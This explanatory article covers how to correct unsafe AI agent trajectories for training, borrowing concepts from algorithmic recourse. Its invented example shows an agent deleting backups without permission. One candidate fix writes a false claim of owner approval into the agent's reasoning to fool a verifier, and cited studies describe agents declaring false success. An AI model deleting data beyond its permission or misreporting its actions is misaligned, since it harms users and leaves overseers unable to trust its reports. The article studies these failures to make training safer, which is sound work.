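# What counts as a valid minimal correction of an unsafe agent action sequence

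## Failed trajectories, corrections and the vocabulary of recourse

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, open files, send messages or search a database. It works through a task by using these tools one after another, and the software around it records the steps. When the agent does something unsafe partway through, developers can replace the bad step in that record with a better one and train a model on the edited version. A *correction* is a new version of one or more steps of a failed run, proposed as what the agent should have done.

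Many edits will turn a bad record into one that passes inspection, but the lessons that can be drawn from them differ. Some are *spurious fixes*, which succeed in the recorded case for a reason that does not hold in similar cases. Researchers who study automated decisions about people met a version of this problem earlier. They look for the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, typically a bank's refusal of a loan, and have found that this change can be one that nobody should recommend. Most of their vocabulary also applies to agents, but one of their basic assumptions does not.

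### Trajectories and verdicts

A *trajectory* is the ordered record of an agent's thoughts, actions and observations during one task. It is made up of *steps*, each containing one thought (text in which the model reasons about what to do), the action that follows it (usually a tool call) and the observation that comes back. In the disk-space example, a short invented trajectory, a user tells an agent to free 40 GB on a full disk.

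1. The agent lists the disk. It sees a directory /backup of 120 GB, a directory /build-cache of 55 GB and a text file, RETENTION.txt, which it does not open.
2. It deletes /backup.
3. It checks the free space.
4. It reports success.

If the agent had opened RETENTION.txt, it would have found that caches may be deleted but backups need the owner's approval first. No one had approved any deletions.

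Two news reports from the late summer of 2026 describe this kind of accident: Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI lists avoiding data-destructive actions among the aims of safety training.

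Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, write a trajectory of $T$ steps as

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T, o_T).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, meaning the task instruction together with all earlier actions and observations. The action $a_t$ is what the model produces in that state, including both its thought and its tool call, and $o_t$ is what the environment returns. The model is a *policy* $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over actions given the state, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. The run ends in an outcome $y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The state contains only what has reached the agent. At step 2 of the disk-space run, it includes the filename RETENTION.txt but not the file's text.

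A *verifier* is the program, model or person that sets $y$ by judging whether a trajectory is safe and successful, and its output is the *verdict*. A verifier that measures only free space would pass the disk-space run, while one that compares the deleted files with the retention rules would fail it. A verifier that reads only the agent's closing message can miss earlier harm. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, point out that an agent can finish with a harmless-looking reply after it has leaked sensitive data or obeyed an instruction that an attacker slipped into its input. They also count *over-refusal*, declining or abandoning permitted work, as a failure.

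### From an edit to a training example

As Yin and colleagues observe, a verifier can flag that an agent followed an injected instruction without supplying the trajectory the agent should have produced instead. A person or a model has to write that trajectory to give developers an example to imitate.

The simplest method is for a person to edit the trajectory by hand. *Trajectory Correction → SFT/DPO Training Data*, a manual page for the annotation tool Potato, describes a screen that shows each step of a run beside an editable copy. The annotator corrects the copy, for example by fixing the spelling of an argument in a search call, and the tool exports the result in two formats. The first pairs the task with the corrected trajectory, as text for a model to imitate. The second also includes the original trajectory, and labels the corrected one "chosen" and the original "rejected".

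Li and colleagues instead ask a stronger model for alternative actions. Yin and colleagues ask the model that failed, which makes their corrections *on-policy*, meaning that the model being trained produces them. When Yin and colleagues sampled eight repairs per failure from a model with eight billion parameters, some of the raw repairs were still unsafe, some only refused the task, and others were invalid or unfinished. Corrections therefore need to pass tests before anyone trains on them.

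Whoever writes it, a correction enters training in one of the two forms that Potato exports. In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, training adjusts the weights so that the target actions become more probable given what came before them. Li and colleagues write the quantity to minimise, over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of tasks $q$ with their trajectories, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,\tau)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

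Each term is large when the model gives the target action a low probability, so minimizing the sum raises those probabilities. If developers train on the corrected step alone, the sum is just $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t^{+} \mid s_t)$, where $a_t^{+}$ is the corrected action. *GeoDisaster* (2026), which trains cooperating agents for geographic analysis of disasters, builds its training data one step at a time. Its developers collect the most common errors (repeated plans, invalid tool calls, stopping too early) and replace each with a checkable recovery action for the same state. They avoid imitating unedited successful runs, because a run can succeed despite a violation that later actions made up for, and a model that imitates it learns to tolerate violations.

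The second form also keeps the failed action. Li and colleagues store the shared history, the better action and the original action as a triple $(s_t, a_t^{+}, a_t^{-})$, and training raises the probability of the better action relative to the original. A *correction pair* is the original step and its correction, given the same preceding history and used as one training example. Because both steps follow the same history, anything the model learns from the pair must come from the difference between them. Potato's export is coarser because it compares two whole trajectories that share only the task instruction.

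One can also keep the steps and edit the task. *AgentHER* (2026) takes a failed trajectory and looks for a different instruction that the same steps would have fulfilled. The new instruction qualifies if the observations support every factual claim in it and two language-model judges are each independently confident enough that the run carries it out. A search that answered the wrong question can then still serve as a training example. The method looks poorly suited to unsafe actions. Applied to the disk-space run, it could yield the instruction "delete the backups and report the free space", which would make step 2 an example of correct behavior.

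### A refused loan

The idea of finding the smallest change that would reverse an outcome entered machine learning largely as a way to explain decisions to the people they affect. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, imagine a bank that turns down an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 and tells the applicant that £45,000 would have secured the loan. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which names some input values and gives others that would have produced a different output, with everything else held constant. It gives the applicant something to use without describing the inside of the bank's model, which may have millions of parameters. Ideally, the alternative describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision comes out differently, a notion Wachter and colleagues take from philosophers' work on counterfactuals.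 Later work took up their caution that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to hear about, because some variables are hard or impossible to alter.

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) define *recourse* as a person's ability "to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model". Their method searches for the easiest permitted change to an applicant's features that would lead to approval, and lists the options in what they call a flipset. In their illustration, a refused applicant could go from five credit cards to three, reduce a debt from 3,250 dollars to 1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. The search excludes changes a person can't make, such as lowering their age or losing a doctorate. For the linear models in the paper, it can also prove that no permitted change would work, which means the person has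 no recourse.

### The nearest input and the cheapest action

Wachter's applicant and Ustun's flipset answer slightly different questions. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, separate them as two optimisation problems. Write $x^{F}$ for the applicant's actual features and $h$ for the bank's model. The first problem, in lightly simplified notation, asks for the nearest input that flips the decision:

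$$x^{*} \in \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathrm{dist}(x, x^{F}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) \neq h(x^{F}).$$

The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the inputs that count as realistic, and dist is some measure of how far apart two applicants are. The second problem asks for the cheapest action that flips the decision once its consequences have played out:

$$a^{*} \in \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}(x^{F})} \; \mathrm{cost}(a; x^{F}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h\big(x(a)\big) \neq h(x^{F}).$$

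Here $\mathcal{A}(x^{F})$ is the set of actions this applicant can take, and $x(a)$ is the applicant's situation after taking action $a$, including whatever else changes as a result.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses a small example to show how far apart the answers can be. A bank lends when salary plus five times the account balance reaches 225,000 dollars. The applicant earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in the bank, for a total of 200,000. Solving the first problem gives a salary of 100,000 (a third more) or a balance of 30,000 (a fifth more). But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that 22,500 of the applicant's balance comes from salary and 2,500 from other sources. Then a raise of about 13%, to 85,000, also raises the balance to 28,000 without further effort, and the total reaches 225,000.

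The calculation has three steps: inferring the applicant's background circumstances from the facts (the 2,500), imposing the action, and recomputing everything downstream. Skipping the last step can also cause the opposite error, making an action look more effective than it is. In a second example from the same paper, a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual explanation recommended more elevation. The temperature drops by a degree for every hundred metres, so the predicted yield may not improve.

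Most papers solve the first problem anyway. Karimi and colleagues, whose survey tabulates more than fifty papers, attribute this to the extra assumptions in the second problem, which requires a causal model of the applicant's world.

Both problems have a counterpart in editing trajectories. Suppose somebody changes step 2 of the disk-space run so that the agent deletes /build-cache, but leaves the rest of the text alone. Step 3 still shows the free space from removing 120 GB, though the new action frees only 55 GB. That edit answers the first problem, but the later steps show results the new action would not have produced. To answer the second, someone has to find out what the disk would have looked like. A developer often has an advantage over a bank's customer here, because a test environment can run again. *Replay* means running the environment from the edited step onward to see what follows.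 *CausalFlow* (2026) does this for agents, substituting a minimally edited step and re-executing everything after it.

### Sparsity, proximity, plausibility and actionability

Both optimisation problems leave open what counts as small, realistic or possible. The literature uses four criteria to fill these in.

Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, measure *sparsity* by counting the altered features and *proximity* by adding up the absolute sizes of the changes. A change can be small by one measure and large by the other. For example, an applicant who greatly raises one figure changes only one feature but ends up far from the starting point, while an applicant who slightly adjusts six figures changes more features but stays close. For a trajectory, sparsity is how few elements an edit changes, and proximity is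 how far the edited version lies from the original under a chosen distance, which takes some care to define for text and tool calls.

*Plausibility* concerns whether the altered case could realistically exist. Karimi and colleagues found three definitions in use: the values must fall within their permitted ranges, the case must lie in a well-populated region of the data, or the case must resemble an actual or typical example. Wachter and colleagues showed that a search without such constraints can return impossible cases. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. For one Black student with a grade-point average of 3.3, the search changed race, which was coded as 0 or 1, to −0.3. When they restricted race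 to those two values, the search changed the grade-point average to 5.3, which is off the scale.

A better distance measure made every value realistic. For the same student, the answer became an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28, an unchanged grade-point average, and being white. The student cannot change race, so the advice still lacks *actionability*, which requires that the person be able to make the change. The survey by Karimi and colleagues sorts variables into three classes: those a person can change directly, such as a bank balance; those that change only as a consequence of something else, such as a credit score; and those that never change, such as a birthplace.

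They illustrate the difference between plausibility and actionability with a PhD student from the Middle East who is denied a US visa to attend a conference. Students with similar records from other countries do get visas, so a version of this student with a different birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot change where they were born. Conversely, a person may take a series of possible actions and end up with a profile so unusual that the model cannot classify it reliably.

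The parts of a trajectory fit the three classes of variable. The agent chooses its thoughts and actions. Observations change only as a consequence of actions, so a correction can't directly replace the reading for free space. The user's instruction and the contents of RETENTION.txt are fixed. An edited trajectory is plausible if it could realistically have occurred, and a corrected action is actionable if the agent had the tools, permissions and information to take it at that moment. The information condition has no close parallel in the loan case, where the bank gives the applicant the advice before the applicant acts.

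Sabu and colleagues treat actionability as a hard constraint, sparsity and proximity as preferences, and plausibility as a desirable property outside the definition of recourse. That ordering seems a sensible starting point for agents as well. However, none of the four criteria requires *improvement*, which is a change in the real state of affairs and not only in the verdict.

### Where the analogy strains

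Recourse advises a person who faces a fixed model. Wachter and colleagues set two formulas next to each other that make the assumption easy to see. To train a classifier $f_w$ on inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, a developer solves

$$\arg\min_{w} \; \ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big) + \rho(w),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error and $\rho$ discourages extreme weights. The data stay put and the weights $w$ move. To find a counterfactual $x'$ with the desired output $y'$, one solves

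$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x_i, x'),$$

where $d$ is the distance and a growing $\lambda$ forces the output towards its target. Now the weights stay put and the input moves.

Correcting an agent involves both operations, each on a different model. First, someone edits the trajectory until a fixed verifier passes it. Here the verifier plays the role of the bank, and the trajectory that of the loan application. Training then keeps the edited trajectory fixed and updates the weights of the policy that produced the original. A loan applicant can decide whether to follow recourse advice, but training changes the policy without any such decision.

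This changes the reasons for preferring a small correction. Recourse seeks small changes because a person has to make them, by saving money or studying for years. An agent can open a text file with almost no effort, so sparing it effort is no reason to prefer a short edit. The better reasons concern training. A small edit shows more precisely which behaviour should change, and it probably stays closer to what the model would produce anyway. Recourse can get an applicant the loan, but even a good correction cannot restore the backups deleted in the disk-space run. It can help only in other runs, where the retrained model will take actions that nobody has yet checked.

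There is some precedent for using counterfactuals to change a model. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and van Deursen (2026) generate them while a classifier is still learning and use them to adjust it. They aim for a classifier whose counterfactual explanations are plausible and actionable, and they also report better resistance to adversarial inputs. Adjusting a classifier this way is still very different from teaching an agent to act differently at step 2 of a task.

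Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that definitions built for single classifications do not transfer directly to agents that learn by trial and error, because such agents act in sequence and have goals and plans. In a trajectory, unlike in a loan application, each action helps determine the inputs to the next, and an action that looks wrong in isolation may belong to a sensible plan.

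### Five corrections for the disk-space run

Suppose a developer has the four-step record from the disk-space example, which has been judged unsafe, and collects five candidate corrections from different annotators and models.

| Label | Correction | Space freed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The agent refuses the task at the start. | None |
| B | The agent still deletes /backup, but its thought at step 2 now claims that the owner has approved. | 120 GB |
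| C | At step 2 the agent deletes /build-cache instead of /backup. | 55 GB |
| D | The agent reads RETENTION.txt, then deletes /build-cache, then reports. | 55 GB |
| E | At step 2 the agent deletes a 60 GB log archive instead of /backup. | 60 GB |

All five candidates start from the same instruction and the same disk, and the owner of the backups gave no approval in any of them. B is the only candidate that leaves every action unchanged and alters just the reasoning. The log archive in E is not in the listing from step 1 and was found only in a later audit of the disk.

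## Fixing the failure versus changing the verdict

Papers on recourse usually count a recommendation as *valid* if following it reverses the model's decision. By that standard, correction B from the disk-space example can be valid. It still deletes /backup, but adds a false claim of owner approval to the agent's thought. A verifier that accepts the claim will pass the run, although the backups are gone.

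A loan applicant may be content with a reversed decision because they wanted the loan, but a developer needs the verdict only as evidence of what the agent did. The edited step becomes an example for a model to imitate, so a correction that gets a good verdict without preventing the harm teaches the model to cause it.

### Treating the symptoms

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a favourable prediction, from improvement in the state that the model is meant to predict. An action that brings acceptance without improvement *games* the model.

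Their example is a hospital that admits visitors without a recent test only if a model predicts that they are free of Covid. Symptoms are a good predictor of infection, but a rejected visitor can take cough drops, lose the symptoms and get in while still infected.

König and colleagues also simulate the case. Half the visitors are vaccinated. Among the vaccinated, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated, and symptoms match infection status 95% of the time. A simple classifier fitted to 2,000 such visitors admits everyone without symptoms, regardless of vaccination. Suppressing symptoms takes 0.1 units of effort and getting vaccinated takes 0.5, so a search for the change that flips the decision with the least effort selects cough drops. Everyone who takes them gets in. The classifier's accuracy on these people falls from roughly 95% to 5%, because only 5% of them were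 free of Covid.

Suppose the hospital then refits the classifier on data that include the cough-drop takers. The new version rejects unvaccinated visitors whether or not they have symptoms, so taking cough drops works only for people who were already vaccinated. Based on the simulation's probabilities, they make up about 13% of the people the first version rejected.

The hospital could make its classifier ignore symptoms, but the classifier would lose accuracy because symptoms are informative. König and colleagues instead leave the classifier unchanged and restrict the advice.

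### The cheapest action that probably works

They define the *improvement confidence* of an action $a$ as

$$\gamma(a) = P\big(Y^{\text{post}} = 1 \mid do(a),\, x^{\text{pre}}\big).$$

$Y^{\text{post}} = 1$ means that the real state is good afterwards (no infection), $x^{\text{pre}}$ is what was known about the person beforehand, and $do(a)$ means that the person actually carries out the action. The recommendation is then the cheapest action that reaches a chosen confidence $\bar\gamma$:

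$$\arg\min_{a} \; \mathrm{cost}(a, x^{\text{pre}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \gamma(a) \geq \bar\gamma.$$

This is the same minimization over actions as in the first section, except that the constraint now applies to the real state instead of the output of the decision model $h$.

Under the simulation's probabilities, an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms has about a 0.5% chance of being healthy, and cough drops don't change that. For vaccination, the three-step calculation from the first section gives about 99.5%. With $\bar\gamma$ at 95%, only vaccination qualifies of the two actions, at five times the cost of cough drops.

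That calculation needs the full causal model. If developers know only which variables influence which, they can only calculate an average over people who share the characteristics that the action leaves unchanged. In this example, that group is everybody, and the figure for vaccination drops to 91%, below the target.

In an earlier version of the idea, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, required the action to improve the prediction and the real state together. The 2022 paper drops the prediction. If improvement already brings acceptance, a second constraint adds nothing, and if it doesn't, the constraint withholds a real remedy because of a flaw in the classifier. Acceptance mostly follows in any case. For a predictor whose average score after the action equals $\gamma$, with an acceptance threshold $t$, the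 probability of acceptance is at least

$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, that is 90%.

The experiments compare three kinds of advice: the nearest input that flips the decision, the action that flips it with the least effort (causal recourse), and the action that improves the real state with the least effort. Each setting had ten runs of 200 people. The figures below are for the versions that rely on the full causal model, with a 95% target for the two methods that use one.

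| Setting | Nearest input: accepted / improved | Causal recourse: accepted / improved | Improvement-focused: accepted / improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covid screening | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 95% / 95% |
| Hiring programmers | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 98% / 98% |
| Three variables, one an effect of the target | 98% / 17% | 100% / 23% | 98% / 96% |
| Three variables, all causes of the target | 100% / 41% | 100% / 49% | 100% / 95% |

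In the hiring case, both acceptance-focused methods recommended that every applicant polish their GitHub profile, for example by adding commits. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience. The average cost was 0.11 for causal recourse and 11.23 for the improvement-focused method.

In the last row, nobody can game the classifier because every variable affects the outcome. Half the people still fail to improve, because the search stops as soon as the prediction crosses the threshold, where the classifier is only about 50% sure. Likewise, the smallest edit that flips a verdict on a trajectory tends to land where the verifier is least certain.

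König and colleagues also tested whether other classifiers, trained on the same data to similar accuracy, would accept the same people. In the hiring setting, these classifiers accepted 66% to 76% of those who had followed acceptance-focused advice. In the Covid setting, they accepted 99% to 100%, although almost no one had improved. A second classifier therefore won't reliably expose gaming, and a panel of similar model judges may well all accept a bad correction.

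All of these results assume correct causal knowledge, which is rare in practice. The data are simulated or partly simulated because only a simulation reveals what would have happened to the same person under a different action.

### When the verifier learns too

Verifiers change, and corrected trajectories may contribute to the change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a decision-maker refits a model on people who followed its own advice. If enough applicants use a tool that generates daily GitHub commits, commits stop predicting skill and the refitted model no longer uses them. In a college-admission setting with real data, acceptance after refitting fell by nearly 80% for both kinds of acceptance-focused advice but did not fall for improvement-focused advice.

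Acting on a real cause helps, but the advice can still stop working when the model is refitted. In one constructed example, a model rejects only people with low autonomy and recommends that they get a degree. The new graduates are less capable than earlier ones, and once they make up 20% of the data, a refitted model rejects everyone with a degree. A degree does increase skill in this example, but the people who received the advice were not typical. Corrected trajectories are also atypical, because they all start from failures.

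Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, design the model and the advice together. Their model gives a person with features $x$ the score $w^\top x$, and the advice is whichever action raises the score most after subtracting its cost. With quadratic costs the answer has a closed form,

$$a^{*} = \frac{\kappa}{2}\, C^{-1} G_x w,$$

where $C$ holds the costs, $G_x$ records how a change in one feature spreads to others, and a larger $\kappa$ means stronger responses. Nothing in the formula refers to the person's true outcome. Heavily weighted, cheap features attract effort whether or not they matter. The true outcome enters through retraining: a separate matrix works out how far each action really changed it, and the developer refits $w$ on the updated features and outcomes. The aim is a *stable* model, one that comes out of retraining unchanged.

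Avasarala and colleagues tested this on a partly simulated loan dataset and on records of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan. The stable models predicted better than ordinary ones once people had acted on the advice, and the advantage grew with $\kappa$. On the loan data, full retraining in every round did not converge at $\kappa$ of 5, 10 and 15, though smaller gradient steps made steady progress. The paper guarantees convergence only for values below about $10^{-8}$, so the experiments went far beyond what the theory covers. The main experiments measure prediction error, not how many people improved, and the method assumes the causal graph is known.

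For agents, the nearest equivalent is a developer who trains both a new policy and a new verifier on corrected runs. If B is labelled safe in that data, the next verifier will learn to accept a deletion because of a written claim of approval. The 2022 paper uses the phrase "a binding commitment to misclassification" for a promise to honour advice that improves nothing.

### Nearly the same problem as an attack

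An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier misclassifies it, such as a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that the formula Wachter and colleagues use to find counterfactuals also produces adversarial examples. The formula requires only that the new input be close to the original and get the desired output, and it has no term for whether that output is correct.

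For a linear score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the overlap can be complete. The smallest change that brings the score to a target $s$ is

$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

a straight step towards the decision boundary. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, show that the method of Wachter and colleagues and two well-known attacks all arrive at this step for suitable parameter settings.

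Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ formally. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that they are formally equivalent, and that counterfactuals explain only when their features mean something to people, as income does and a single pixel doesn't. Freiesleben replies that one could still ask a perfect classifier for the nearest input with a different label and get a sensible answer, but no input could fool it. An adversarial example must therefore be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. In his loan example, a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan would be an ordinary counterfactual, while claiming two more pets than one owns, on a form that nobody checks, would be an attack.

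Freiesleben's distinction is more useful for corrections. We can't tell from the edit and the verdict alone whether B is a repair or an attack on the verifier. We also need to know whether the owner approved.

He also explains why attacks on image classifiers are so easy to find. There are vastly more possible images than any training set can cover, so a search for a close input with a different label will probably find one the classifier never learned to handle. Trajectories are long texts, and the number of possible texts is also vast. So a program that tries many small edits to a trajectory and keeps whatever a model judge passes is doing something very like an attack, even if its developers only wanted repairs.

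### Judges that read and checks that look

Let $y(\tau)$ be the verdict on a trajectory, as before, and let $z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run really did the task and broke no rule. A correction $a_t^{+}$ gains acceptance if the edited run has $y = 1$. To count as an improvement it should satisfy

$$P\big(z(\tau') = 1 \mid s_t, a_t^{+}\big) \geq \bar\gamma,$$

where $\tau'$ is the run that continues from the corrected step. For B this probability is zero, because every continuation starts with /backup deleted and no approval from the owner. The verdict depends on where the verifier looks. A judge that reads the agent's thoughts and trusts them will pass B. A program that lists the disk afterwards and compares the missing files with the approvals on record will fail it.

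Agents make unfounded claims even when no editor has intervened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares what agents say at the end of a task with the state of the underlying database. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, were *false successes*, in which the agent declared the task complete but the database showed otherwise. On another benchmark, a model with extended reasoning did no better, and its reasoning tended to argue that the task was complete instead of checking. Model judges took the same surface signals of completion as evidence of success.

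Direct checks work better than model judges where developers can build them. *OpenComputer* (2026) scored 120 runs of computer-using agents with a program that read the application's state and with a model judge, then compared both with human verdicts. The program agreed with people on 113 runs and the model judge on 95. The gap was much smaller on individual checklist items, where agreement was 97.3% for the program and 92.2% for the judge. Small errors add up when a task-level verdict depends on several items.

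*BabelJudge* (2026) lists weaknesses of model judges, including a preference for longer trajectories and a tendency to overlook a wrong value passed to a tool. The second weakness would be serious in the disk-space example, where the original step 2 and correction C differ only in the directory name.

B is also a peculiar training example, because the claim of approval is the only difference a model could learn from. This matters because reasoning can steer what an agent does next. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents on files that were either locked or unlocked. When agents in the locked case were given reasoning written for the unlocked case, they moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs for one model and 41 of 104 for another. Neither model moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning. Editing only the explicit statements about the lock changed the action in just one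 pair. A single false sentence may therefore do little within one run, but a model that has learned to produce a whole line of reasoning in which permission exists could well act on it.

A check of the final state can also miss failures. It covers only what its programmer listed, and a leaked password leaves the disk looking the same as before. If it tests only for damage, it will also pass a refusal. So $z$ has to include everything the run did to the world, and any program that measures it only approximates it.

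### What a judge's errors put into a training set

The clearest figures on bad repairs come from *CausalFlow*, where each repair replaces a single step. It used a model judge to determine success on two of its benchmarks, SealQA Hard (difficult questions that need web searches) and MedBrowseComp (medical questions answered by browsing). The researchers then manually reviewed 30 accepted repairs from each benchmark.

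On SealQA Hard, they could not decide about eight of the 30 repairs, and the judge had assessed 20 of the other 22 correctly (90.9%). On MedBrowseComp, one repair was unclear, and the judge had assessed 25 of the other 29 correctly (86.2%). The paper accordingly lowers its repair rates from 21.9% to 19.9% of failed runs on SealQA Hard and from 44.5% to 38.4% on MedBrowseComp.

When repairs are used as training pairs, each false one labels a failure as the better action. *CausalFlow* produced 32 repairs on SealQA Hard and 149 on MedBrowseComp, so at the rates above, about three and 21 of them would be false, or roughly 13% of the combined set. These estimates are uncertain because the samples are small. Under the paper's 95% confidence intervals, the number of false pairs from MedBrowseComp could be from eight to 46. If all eight unclear cases on SealQA Hard were false, a third of the audited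 repairs there would be false.

The prompt used to generate repairs also contained the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the share of proposals that succeeded fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard and from 64.7% to 58.7% on MedBrowseComp. On a programming benchmark, where success is determined by running the code, the share rose from 54.3% to 60.6%. Some of the repairs on the search tasks may therefore have succeeded because the prompt included an answer that the original agent didn't have.

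Nor is a judge's precision a fixed property that developers can carry from one project to the next. Suppose a share $r$ of candidate corrections really works, and the judge passes a share $s$ of the good ones and a share $f$ of the bad ones. The fraction of accepted corrections that are false is

$$\frac{f(1-r)}{f(1-r) + s\,r}.$$

If a judge accepts 90% of good corrections and 5% of bad ones, and half the candidates are good, about 5% of the corrections it accepts are bad. If only a tenth of the candidates are good, as might happen with hard failures, that share rises to 33%.

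Repeated sampling makes this worse. If none of the $K$ candidates for a failure works and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will wrongly accept at least one with probability $1-(1-f)^K$. At $f = 5\%$, that is 14% for three candidates, the number *CausalFlow* tries per step, and 34% for eight. Choosing the smallest accepted edit could also add to the problem, because rewording a thought often takes fewer changes than altering what the agent does.

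Developers can audit a sample of accepted corrections from each kind of task by hand, and check the state directly wherever a wrong label would be dangerous. For deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, even a 5% rate of false pairs seems too high, because each false pair presents a harmful action as the fix.

### When the verdict was wrong

Sometimes the agent did nothing wrong and the verifier made the mistake. Suppose the agent in the disk-space example had read RETENTION.txt and deleted only /build-cache, but a crude verifier failed the run because it treats deleting any directory as harmful. Here $y = 0$ and $z = 1$. The label needs correcting, and the trajectory should stay as it is.

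If a developer edits a careful, permitted action because a crude verifier flagged it, the search will look for a replacement that passes the verifier, probably a refusal. The resulting pair marks the original action as worse, and enough such pairs would teach the model to over-refuse.

*Agent World Model* (2026) describes a case from its simulated environments in which an agent was supposed to create a routine and the environment malfunctioned. A strict program that compared the database before and after found no difference and would have reported failure. But the trajectory showed that the request had succeeded in a way that left nothing further to change. The paper's system reached the right verdict by using code to extract evidence from the database and a model judge to evaluate that evidence against the trajectory. State checks are usually the better evidence, as the comparison in *OpenComputer*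 suggests, but they can also be wrong.

For the equivalent situation in recourse, the 2022 paper uses the term *contestability*, a person's ability to challenge a decision as mistaken, and distinguishes it from recourse. In its example, an event turns someone away because a model has linked their country of origin to Covid risk. Advice on lowering the risk of infection would not address the problem. This person needs an explanation that exposes the model's reliance on their origin, so that they can dispute it. Such an explanation has to be faithful to the model, including its flaws, whereas recourse has to be faithful to the world.

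A developer should therefore establish $z$ before looking for an edit. If a person who examines the run and its effects can't name a harm, a broken rule or an unfinished task, the run has no failure to correct. If the verifier turns out to be at fault, the same fault has probably affected other runs, and any corrections accepted under the old rule need to be judged again.

Relabelling can also be abused, since changing a 0 to a 1 is the easiest way to make a failure disappear. Evidence for a new label has to come from outside the agent's account. A dated message in which the owner approves the deletion would be a reason to re-examine the original disk-space run, but the sentence that B inserts into the agent's thought would not be, because it is part of that account.

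## What would have happened after the edit

In correction C, the agent deletes /build-cache instead of /backup, but step 3 still shows the old free-space reading, which is now 65 GB too high. If the agent quotes that reading in its report at step 4, the report is wrong too.

C succeeds here despite the stale reading because the user asked for 40 GB. If the user had asked for 60 GB, C would fall short and the stale reading would hide the shortfall. Imitation training on the whole edited trajectory would also teach the model steps 3 and 4 as responses to an observation that C could not have produced. A correction pair for step 2 avoids this problem because it ends at the corrected action, but someone still has to find out what the new action would lead to before labelling it the better one.

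A developer can rerun the environment with the edited actions, use a model to predict the rest of the run, or infer what would have happened if chance events had turned out as they did in the original run.

### Running the environment again

Replay needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. *TrajEvolve* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method that relies on replay, lists simulated household and shopping tasks, programming, and web search as suitable. Web search seems the least suitable of these, since the pages a query returns change over time.

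The agent's view of the run also has to be rolled back. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the environment and the agent's context together, and replays the earlier outputs and tool results from a log instead of regenerating them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn against pairing a repaired history with a world that the error has already damaged. In the disk-space example, the agent's history would show it deleting /build-cache while /backup was missing from the disk, a combination that no real run produces.

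Even a careful restoration can miss part of the state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took 24 states from a test environment in which tool calls fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed script and no language model. The restored snapshots matched the originals exactly, but when continued they diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. Five copies of each snapshot always matched each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The snapshots had not saved the current position in the stream of random numbers that decides which calls fail. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates. The final grades were the same in every condition, so checking only outcomes would also have missed the problem.

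The language model adds randomness of its own. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, recorded 536 failed runs by teams of agents on web tasks and tried to reproduce the failures. Rerunning the task from the beginning reproduced the failure 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded results up to a chosen point and then letting the agents continue reproduced it 81% of the time. So the failure did not recur in about a fifth of these replays, even though nobody had corrected anything and the model ran at its least random setting.

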